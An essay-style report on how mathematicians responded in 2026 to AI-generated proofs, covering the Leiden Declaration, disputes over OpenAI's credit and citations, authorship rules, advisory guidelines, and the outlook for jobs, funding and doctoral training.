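The declaration grew out of a conference in September 2025 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, the Netherlands. About 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, philosophers, historians and computer scientists. A working group of sixteen then spent eight months on the 11-page text. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that no other writing project had involved "so much debate for such a short text".

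The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration. Its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence, according to Gizmodo. About 130 people had signed the declaration by the time it came out, and more than 2,600 had signed by the end of June.

The working group starts from five values: proofs provide certainty and understanding; particular people take credit for a result and answer for it; anyone can check an argument without secret knowledge or private equipment; mathematicians judge work by shared standards; and mathematicians decide for themselves what to study.

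The group thinks AI threatens all five. Models produce convincing arguments that are wrong, and they repeat other people's ideas without citing them. Universities and funders may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would hurt anyone who can't get the best models or doesn't want to use them. Companies announce results in press releases before specialists can evaluate them. Researchers may come to prefer questions that suit machines. In UC San Diego's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics*, Karthik Ganapathy, a member of the group, attributes this last danger to an imbalance of power between companies, which can offer attractive work, and universities, which are short of money.

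The Leiden Declaration addresses eleven of its recommendations to individual mathematicians, eight to mathematical organizations and non-profit funders, and four to policymakers. It asks organizations to insist on peer review for AI results and to support public laboratories independent of industry, and it asks governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. The declaration appeals to the companies separately, because mathematicians have no recognized say in the companies' decisions.

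### What authors should do

The first recommendation is that every paper include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources behind it. Tao calls the declaration an excellent starting point. He most wants to avoid authors hiding their use of AI because they fear criticism. In his own essay he discloses that AI helped him search the literature, draw diagrams, complete sentences and turn his slides into a paper.

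The group left the form of these disclosures open, and some are much more useful than others. *Thompson's groups are sofic* (2026) has a good one. ChatGPT produced the first proof for one of the groups in the title during a long session with the first author on 6 October. The paper describes how that proof worked and why it was weaker than the one the authors then developed and printed. This shows readers what the machine found and what people added, which a list of tools would not.

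Authors should also make referees' work easier by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. A formal proof helps only if it proves the main result, and Buzzard found that some of the Lean code in OpenAI's October release did not.

Models are poor at tracing where ideas came from, so authors who use them should look for the sources and credit them. If they can't do this satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. Responsibility for both the arguments and the citations "remains exclusively with the human authors".

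Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", the Leiden Declaration goes further and recommends that credit and responsibility go only to humans, never to an automated system. The group argues that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". Few mathematicians would dispute the part about responsibility, but the part about credit became hard to apply on 1 August, when OpenAI published arguments that no person had thought of.

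### Ten results for $2,000

An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, had solved or substantially advanced ten well-known problems. The results included a better limit on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional spaces, a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about operator algebras, and the first known group that is not "sofic". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Staff then used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model formalized each one in Lean.

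Another of the ten concerned quantum parallel repetition, a problem Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) counted that work among his proudest. His reaction the next day began with "Wow" and included "a complicated mix of feelings".

Others were angry. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof about packing balls depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented this argument as its own. Miller said the company was running roughshod over earlier work "in a deliberate way", and that this pointed to research misconduct.

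The complaint about the non-sofic group was different, and seeing why takes some mathematics. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. The whole numbers under addition are an easy example. There are infinitely many of them, but turning the hand of a clock with a million hours imitates adding two numbers below a thousand, because the hand doesn't go all the way around. For other groups, the imitation may have to go wrong on a small share of the objects. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a group that wasn't sofic.

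The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest describes the proof's four steps. Some groups have a kind of rigidity called property (T). Gábor Kun of the institute proved that any finite network that approximates such a group splits, after slight changes, into pieces that are each very well connected. Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology then studied a good approximation consisting of a single piece. They showed that if the elements of a second group commute with those of the rigid group, every finite part of the second group's multiplication table must appear exactly in some finite group. Astra matched up Kun's separate pieces and extracted one to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. Finally, it used Thompson's group V as the second group. V does not meet the Kun–Thom condition, so the larger group that contains it cannot be sofic.

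The first two steps date from 2016 and 2019. Yet OpenAI had claimed in its announcement that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The manuscript was fairer, listing the results of Kun and of Kun and Thom as the two main ingredients. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit and blamed the company's publicity.

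OpenAI withdrew the "no progress" claim on 3 August. It told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper that week. The bibliography of *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) dates the updated version to 6 August.

According to Notebookcheck, Thom later said that OpenAI gave him a misleading answer when he asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions were part of the training data behind the proof. OpenAI had not publicly replied to his posts. Buckmaster asked a similar question about his own drafts in September, and outsiders cannot check whether the material was used in either case.

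Whether the missing citation to Miller was misconduct depends on what the people responsible knew. Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American in May that if a human had known about similar results and left them out, it "would be professional malpractice". Miller has shown that the argument was not new, but I don't think he has shown that anyone at OpenAI knew this and hid it. Carelessness would also explain the omission, but it is a poor excuse for a company whose model could have searched the literature for a few dollars. It would not be an acceptable excuse under the Leiden rules, which make the people responsible for a paper answerable for its citations as well, whereas OpenAI had promised to answer only for correctness.

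### Who signs a proof that a machine found

OpenAI defended its choice of byline in the same announcement. It argued that attribution should honestly reflect how people or machines produced a result, so claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". This argument is better than the company's critics tend to allow, because anyone who put their own name on Astra's proof without comment would gain a reputation for work they hadn't done, and readers who found out would have good reason to feel cheated.

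The argument for naming human authors is based on what an author does after publication. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. In *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, Fournier-Facio (2026) gives a more practical reason. After he posted a short note on OpenAI's result on the evening of the announcement, other mathematicians wrote to him. Two pointed out missing citations, and others corrected a mistake, told him where an idea had first appeared and simplified his last step. He writes that this kind of exchange is an essential part of doing mathematics, and that it is possible only when a paper names its author and gives an email address. In a footnote, he invites the reader to compare OpenAI's paper.

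A company can answer email, as a model can, but it is also a legal entity that can sign a copyright form. Fortnow considers whether a company can be an author in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), written in May after OpenAI listed only itself as the author of the unit distance proof. He compares the proof to the paper announcing the Higgs boson, which lists "ATLAS Collaboration" on its author line and names nearly 3,000 physicists at the end. Following that example, OpenAI should list everyone who worked on the system, with at least one person to handle correspondence. He would not extend this to a model that anyone can use, because it has become a tool. A researcher who solves a problem with such a model should disclose its use but need not make OpenAI a co-author.

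OpenAI's own wording is compatible with naming the people who checked and prepared the paper without implying that they found the proof. The company writes, "We helped prepare the manuscripts," and "we take responsibility for their correctness".

### Separating authorship from discovery

The two positions conflict mainly because a byline has always shown both who found a result and who vouches for it. The same people nearly always did both, and the working group's second value still joins the two roles by describing authors who take credit for a discovery and assume responsibility for it. If a byline meant only that the people named understand the paper and vouch for it, a separate statement could report who or what had found the argument. This would give OpenAI its honest account of the discovery while keeping people responsible for the result, as the working group wants.

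Some mathematicians already write papers in this way. Thom, whose theorem Astra had used in August, is a co-author of *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026). According to its acknowledgments, Harjas Sandhu obtained an AI-generated construction on 7 October that built on one of the manuscripts OpenAI had released the day before. The second author then worked through the proof to make it readable and remove unnecessary parts. The two call the paper a commentary on OpenAI's manuscript. It makes clear who did what and whom to contact about an error.

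The separation works less well for credit. The working group presumably meant credit as reward, since a ban on stating that a model found a proof would contradict its own disclosure rule. A model has no use for a prize or a professorship, but the group's phrase about collective human labour doesn't specify which humans should be rewarded instead. Kun and Thom have an obvious claim for the non-sofic group, since much of the proof relies on their theorems, but nobody has such a claim for Astra's matching step.

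Fortnow's thought experiment raises the same difficulty. Suppose you write a paper by email with a student who contributes half the ideas, and then discover that the student was passing your messages to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. Fortnow thinks the student's name should come off, but that it would feel strange to call yourself the sole author. It would be less strange under the separated system, because you would be the only person vouching for the paper and you would disclose that half the ideas came from ChatGPT. A hiring committee that read only your list of publications would still not know that half the ideas weren't yours.

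### An advisory group and its guidelines

None of this helps with a proof that nobody can vouch for. By September OpenAI had many such proofs. On the 21st it announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

Relations between mathematicians and the AI companies were already bad. Twenty-five Fields medallists had published a protest against the companies' conduct ten days earlier, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the protest by 22 September. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that it had been too urgent for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration.

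OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine unpaid members, including Gowers, Wood, Vakil, the physicist Edward Witten, and Ulrike Tillmann, the vice president of the International Mathematical Union. The members can advise any AI company but have no authority over it.

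Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, expected the companies to spin whatever the group said. He joined anyway because recent releases had shown "abject levels of scholarship", and he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better would be in no position to complain. Jerome Buzzi replied under the post that if the companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to teach them.

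The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. It opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If companies continue anyway, it recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the result, the company should still release it promptly, but take on a list of duties. OpenAI, which said it had drawn on this advice, released its 722 manuscripts a week later.

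| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| No more testing of advanced problems on private models | Defended the testing as important and continued it |
| A thorough search for earlier work, and proofs written like ordinary papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub while exploring alternatives |
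| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied them for a large minority of results and promised more |
| An account of how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it had tried |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by existing non-profit institutions | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, with details to follow |

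The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) accused OpenAI the next day of ignoring the group's central premise and called the release "a demonstration of power". The Association was right about the first row of the table. In the other rows, OpenAI did part of what the group wanted or postponed it. OpenAI also gave figures on attempted problems, which Tao had complained in July were missing. Searching the literature was probably the easiest duty for a company with such models to carry out, and after Miller's complaint OpenAI should have done it first.

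### Could anyone give the talk?

Tao's simpler test is that authors should be able to give an expert talk on a result, crediting earlier work, before they publish it, even if Lean has verified the proof.

The non-sofic group is a good test case because experts took it up so quickly. Fournier-Facio saw an early version on 31 July and went through it with two colleagues. By the following evening he could identify the main new idea, a criterion that every sofic group of a certain form must satisfy. He thought experts who knew the Kun–Thom theorem could probably have proved the criterion, but might never have thought to state it. He also used it to build a different non-sofic group without the algebra in OpenAI's example. Unlike OpenAI's group, his is torsion-free, which means that repeating any element other than the identity never leads back to the identity. This work takes at least as much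 understanding as giving a talk. Thom soon explained the proof publicly too, and on 7 August he and Kun posted a more robust construction.

So on the day of the announcement at least one person could have given the talk, but he wasn't an author. OpenAI was, and a company can't give a talk. Tao's rule would have required it to name someone who could, either on its staff or among the specialists who had seen the draft. This might have caused a delay of a few days. Anyone preparing the talk would have had to explain what Kun and Thom contributed in 2016 and 2019, and would surely have noticed that the claim of a decade without progress was false.

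The rule has much harsher consequences for Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could give an expert talk on the proof when he released it, yet within two days volunteers had used it to obtain Robin's inequality. Withholding the code would have delayed that work without helping anyone understand the proof sooner. Tao can avoid this consequence because his essay uses "publication" to mean acceptance by the community, for instance in a journal. Alpöge could then release his Lean files at once and wait until someone understood them before submitting a paper. AGMAI's guidelines for results that nobody understands rely on the same distinction between release and publication.

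Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises another objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He was answering the Fields medallists, but his point also applies to Tao's rule. He compares AI proofs to the classification of finite simple groups and thinks it may "take a village" to understand an AI proof. Tao's wording allows for a group, since he speaks of authors in the plural and several could divide the talk. Together they would have to cover every part, though, and assembling enough people for a long machine proof could take years.

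### What institutions reward

Rules about bylines and talks will change little if jobs still go to whoever has the most theorems. The Leiden working group lists hiring and funding among the things AI may distort, but none of its 23 recommendations covers what a hiring committee should count. Bachman complains in *The Leiden Declaration* that these recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values, and he is right on this point. The old link between first proofs and jobs, which Bessis calls the theorem economy, is part of that culture.

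No hiring committee or major prize appears to have announced a change by early December. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't pay for a proof that only computers have checked, but it hasn't offered money to people who explain one. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard, where one of five working groups discussed how to evaluate and publish research. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026) presents the outcome as ideas for the future, which no department has to follow.

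The closest thing to a working change is a small one, the journal *Mathematical Discourse*, which publishes videos of research talks after peer review. Tao includes it in his list of new projects. A mathematician who can explain a proof well can earn a refereed publication for the talk, though this will help them get a job only if departments count it.

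## Students, teaching and salaries: three meetings of mathematicians in 2026

Departments can count refereed talks or other work in hiring only while they have posts to fill. Most research mathematicians work for universities, which pay them to teach and also expect them to do research. At three meetings in 2026, in San Francisco, Berkeley and London, mathematicians discussed what will happen to their profession, and to the students training for it, now that AI can do much of the research.

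### Forty guests at OpenAI

In early August, about 40 mathematicians spent a day at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, shortly after the company released its ten results. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* names Jacob Tsimerman and Sébastien Bubeck among the organizers. Tsimerman, who had predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, wanted the guests to discuss research and education assuming his prediction was right. He had just announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety.

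Daniel Litt called his talk "The End of Mathematics". In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that nobody has much reason to keep human experts, and "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". The experts would disappear because nobody trained or employed them, which could happen even if they were still useful. Litt thinks this scenario is unlikely, but he told the Post that mathematicians need to act.

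Bubeck told the newspaper that the guests had discussed other futures for mathematics. It might become more like software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or like physics, with AI models serving as the particle accelerators. It might resemble museum work, with AI making the discoveries and people choosing among them. Or mathematicians might move into AI safety.

The number of people employed would differ greatly between these futures. Thousands of physicists can work on one particle accelerator, but a museum needs only a few curators, however many objects it owns. Governments also pay for accelerators, while private companies own the strongest AI models.

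The guests did not agree on what they wanted. Tsimerman said the aim had been to start a dialogue. Drew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought other professions should pay attention, because AI companies treat mathematics as a stand-in for almost any work that takes intelligence.

### "You need to brace"

On 10 September, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Ono had taken leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia to become the founding mathematician of the start-up Axiom Math. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he had asked himself whether writing 20 more papers for specialists would serve science better than joining the AI movement. He warned the audience that they might be graduating into "a profession that might not even exist",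 or one very different from what they expected.

The audience was angry. Quanta Magazine reports that Ono could not get through a slide without more questions, and that one student was not sure what they were supposed to take away from the talk. When Ono said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid the future the students feared, another student, with trembling hands, asked, "What are you doing? What is your 'very best'?" The article does not include Ono's answer, which theHigherGeometer wanted to know. Cole (2026) adds in *Openai Math jolts Berkeley as Ken Ono warns students* that the session ran more than two hours beyond its allotted 50 minutes and that many students stayed afterwards to console one another.

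The student's question was fair, because Ono had a professorship to take leave from and most of the audience did not. But students also needed the warning, because a doctorate takes about five years and someone who started one that month will be looking for a job around 2031.

In August, the day after OpenAI released its ten results, Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that language models threaten the existence of the mathematical community. According to Coda Story, mathematicians, like many other people, fear that graduates won't find jobs and that students are no longer learning properly. More money could ease the first fear, but it would do little for students who never learn to work without AI.

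### Standing room at the Royal Society

The London meeting followed a September letter in which 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI emergency. The letter expressed extreme concern about what the pace of AI development means for humanity, and another 500 mathematicians later endorsed it. In *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, Luckhurst (2026) doubts that a conference was the response the signatories had in mind.

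Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford convened the meeting on 29 October to look for a "constructive" way forward. About 300 people filled the society's headquarters and more than 750 watched online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026). Green opened by saying that mathematics might be entering a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat". Luckhurst found the mood more focused than gloomy. The programme also included new results in number theory.

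The speakers and panellists also discussed publishing, recognition and the prospects of early-career researchers. The society issued a summary on 16 November. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) reprints the society's description of the summary as a selection of points reflecting a range of views, so the summary does not commit anyone to a plan.

### Who pays for mathematicians, and why

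A university may pay a mathematician for months to prove a lemma that a public AI model can prove for a few dollars. Someone setting the university's budget could reasonably ask why it should keep paying for this work.

Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University raised the question of jobs in March. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) gives two reasons why academic mathematicians have jobs. The first is that some students major in mathematics because they enjoy it, and their parents are willing to pay. The second, more substantial reason is that mathematicians teach courses for engineering, business and computer science students, whose fields have strong support from industry and government.

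He thinks both sources of income are at risk. Students may enjoy mathematics less if it becomes asking AI for answers, and engineering departments won't need courses built around homework that AI can do. He finds the survival of professional chess "small comfort", because schools do not require every child to study chess for 13 years and few people can make a living teaching it.

Boaz Barak expects teaching to remain one of mathematicians' main jobs. In *Math after AI*, he argues that people who want to stay in control of their future will need more education as AI becomes more powerful. This is a good reason to teach mathematics widely, but a weaker reason to keep employing mathematicians to do research. A department that has to offer 160 courses a year would need 40 professors if each taught four and spent the remaining time on research, but only 20 if each taught eight and did no research.

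Barak's history of the profession shows that such an arrangement would not be new. Medieval universities mainly taught, and states began to pay scientists for pure research only after royal academies and research universities appeared, from the seventeenth century onwards. Pierre de Fermat worked in law, and Isaac Newton at the Royal Mint. Barak concludes that mathematics can survive another change in who pays for it. He is probably right, but most research posts could disappear even if it does.

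Etingof and Gerovitch give some reasons to expect that posts in academic mathematics will last for a while. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of them specifically for the field, and universities generally cannot spend that money on anything else. Universities also change slowly, and students still attend lectures in person although excellent ones have long been available online. These reasons do not show that mathematicians deserve the money, and a department can still shrink gradually if it leaves posts empty when people retire.

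Public funders can move faster. In autumn 2025 the US National Science Foundation launched an institute, directed by Avigad, to help mathematicians adopt AI and other reasoning software. The budgets of all its other mathematics institutes were falling at the time.

### People who can check the answer

Avigad himself argues that mathematics is valuable because it lets people ask an AI system precise questions and demand answers they can check independently. They can then use AI without handing over their decisions to it.

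For example, an engineer might ask for a proof that a bridge's vibrations will die away, and receive a correct proof that they will stay within a fixed limit. A vibration that follows sin t stays between −1 and 1 but never dies away. An engineer who doesn't know the difference could accept the proof and build a bridge that never stops shaking.

This example requires only undergraduate mathematics, so it supports teaching engineers more than research. Some formal statements, such as that of the classification of finite simple groups, need specialists to read them, but far fewer specialists than a society employs now could do this.

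People who can dispute an AI's results would also be useful. A company with reliable accounting software still hires an outside auditor, because the people who run the software may have an interest in the result. An auditor who relied entirely on the same software would be no help. Avigad's argument therefore requires some mathematicians who can work without AI, even if they normally use it.

In his 13 November talk *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad recalled saying as recently as January that AI had not yet had a substantial impact on mathematics. He now says that everyone is anxious and that even colleagues in other sciences seem to think AI threatens the profession's existence. He still expects mathematics to thrive, because people will need it to use AI safely.

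### Research with no use in sight

Barak also defends research that has no expected use. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote, "Real mathematics has no effects on war," and gave number theory and relativity as examples. Number theory later became the basis of public-key cryptography, and satellite navigation relies on relativity.

A small example shows how number theory can hide a message. It uses 33, the product of the primes 3 and 11. To encrypt a number, the sender cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. To decrypt 31, the receiver raises it to the seventh power and again keeps the remainder, which is 4. This works because cubing x and then taking the seventh power gives x²¹, and a theorem by Leonhard Euler implies that x²¹ and x always leave the same remainder when divided by 33.

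The numbers 33 and 3 can be public, so anyone can send a message. But finding the 7 requires the factors of 33, and ordinary computers would take far too long to find them if the two primes had hundreds of digits. Euler proved his theorem in the eighteenth century, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman based a cipher on it in 1977.

With a delay that long, nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. This is a good argument for funding a wide range of research, but AI systems could also explore questions that have no known use. Barak replies that finding out whether they did this as well as people would take too long, so removing people from the process soon would be unwise. His caution makes sense, because trained researchers would be hard to replace if AI systems turned out to do worse. But the same delay means mathematicians cannot prove they are still needed,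 which weakens their position when a government wants to save money.

Barak adds that curiosity-driven science is good in itself, though he admits he is biased. Avigad agrees that people value mathematics for enjoyment and beauty, but warns that if these are the best arguments for teaching it, "we are in for a rough time". A panellist quoted in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left* also worries about public support, which she considers weak already. She thinks it will be hard to persuade people that mathematicians matter once machines do the work without them.

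### A department of critics

Mark Kisin of Harvard suggests the English department, which universities already fund, as a model for mathematics. In Goforth's *Mathematics may shift to more closely resemble the humanities because of AI*, he says the typical English department is "staffed by people who critique literature" rather than mainly by people who write it. Mathematicians might similarly analyse AI proofs and teach them in seminars.

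Kisin's comparison shows that a subject can have a place at a university even if its scholars don't create what they study, but it gives less reason for optimism about funding. Avigad considers music and art a better comparison than chess, but points out that they too struggle for support. English departments also depend heavily on teaching writing to students of other subjects, much as mathematicians depend on teaching calculus to engineers. A mathematics department made up of critics would therefore still need the service courses that Avigad fears losing.

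Literary critics have another advantage, because many people outside universities read novels and care what others think of them. Machine proofs have hardly any such readers. Literary critics can also learn to read a novel well without writing one. Mathematicians have mostly learned to read proofs by struggling to write their own, so a mathematics department of critics would still need to give students that experience.

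### Learning on problems that AI can solve

Doctoral students learn research by doing it. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, describes a cycle in which a student tries to solve a problem, usually gains some intuition for it, writes up the proof and then takes on another problem. After enough rounds, the student may be able to supervise someone else. Trying to solve the problem used to take the most time, and AI shortens this step the most. A student who skips this step gets the theorem sooner but misses much of the practice.

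A solved problem can still be a good exercise for students who choose not to use AI, but a thesis problem has also had to lead to a publishable result. A student who spends six months proving a lemma unaided may learn as much as students did ten years ago and still have nothing new to publish if somebody else gets a proof from GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

In 2024, as an exchange student, Sidharth Hariharan began the project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing balls in eight dimensions, and it became his master's thesis. In February 2026, when he was a first-year doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, he came to Avigad's office "looking pale" because Math Inc. was about to announce that its AI had finished the formalization. He still had what he had learned from the project, and the company has since worked with his group on how to credit them and promised to help improve the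 code.

AI can also help people learn. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, says he once had to read a 500-page textbook to use tools from an unfamiliar field, without knowing whether the book would be relevant. Mathematicians now often ask AI about such tools instead. This works well for someone who already knows how to study a proof, but it may not teach a beginner to do so.

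In a November talk at Harvard, Terence Tao told students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are "willing to lose", according to Harvard FAS's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026). He leaves most of his programming and literature searches to AI but does the mathematics himself. This advice is harder for beginners to follow, because they can't keep skills they have never acquired and may not know which ones they will need. For example, someone who has never searched the literature unaided may not notice when an AI system misses an important paper.

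Teachers disagree about how much unaided practice to require. Avigad objects to using in-class exams to keep AI out, because engineers will have it at work and should learn to solve problems with it. Students who will later have to judge AI proofs independently need more practice without AI, so one curriculum may not suit both groups. In June, between 55 and 60 people met at University College London to discuss what a mathematics degree should be for, now that AI can perform many of the tasks that students used to practise. IMA's *A Mathematical Sciences Curriculum in the Age of AI* (2026) lists problem solving, programming, statistical analysis and exposition among these tasks.

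If too few students get this training, the effects will be slow to appear. Someone who starts a doctorate at 22 and retires at 67 spends 45 years in the profession. If mathematicians were spread evenly across those ages, ten years without new students would shrink the profession by only about 22%. The older mathematicians could still judge proofs, so funders might see no harm at first. But the missing students would have become the supervisors of later decades, and training replacements would take years. The subtitle of Quanta Magazine's article on the crisis quotes a warning that without change "there's just no more math in 50 years", a little longer than one career.

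### Applications, hiring and moves to companies

No published figures yet show whether students are turning away from mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch write that some young people are having second thoughts, and Avigad says that students and early-career researchers are especially uncertain, but they give no numbers. Most American doctoral programmes close applications in December or early January, so students who had seen this summer and autumn's results were still applying in early December. Future figures will be hard to interpret, because cuts in research funding also affect how many students a department can admit.

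There are no figures on academic hiring since the summer either, because departments make most of their offers in winter and spring. The only record of moves to AI companies is a list of names, including Ono, Tsimerman and Ronen Eldan, who left the Weizmann Institute for OpenAI. The list favours well-known mathematicians, because reporters don't cover a postdoc's change of job as they would a Fields medallist's. Even a complete count would not by itself show whether people were leaving because universities had no jobs for them or because companies had made better offers.

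On 17 and 18 September, Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications held an invitation-only workshop, which it announced in *CMSA Summit on PhD math education in the age of AI* (2026). The 24 participants wrote an eight-page report a week later. *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from the centre's October summit on research, makes specific proposals about careers.

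The October report urges departments to immediately make whatever changes they can. It recommends giving people credit for what they learn from proving something independently, even if AI has produced an overlapping result. Job applicants could submit explanatory videos or other evidence that they can communicate mathematics to different audiences. For now, departments might also let applicants leave future plans out of their research statements, so that applicants don't have to guess which problems AI will solve next.

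The participants also want mathematicians to be able to contribute without using AI, but don't call for AI-free posts like those Max Weinreich proposes. They suggest internships, joint appointments and flexible leave so that people can move between universities, companies and government. That would help graduates who can't find a university post, but might also help companies recruit the people who would have trained the next generation.

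Crediting a student's independent proof addresses part of the training problem, because a thesis could then be worth something even if AI had proved the result first. It would take more faculty time, as the report acknowledges, since examiners would have to find out what the student had learned. Departments could start without new money, but this would only change who gets the available posts. The number of posts will depend much more on whether universities and funding agencies make training and funding young mathematicians a priority, as the report calls on them to do.
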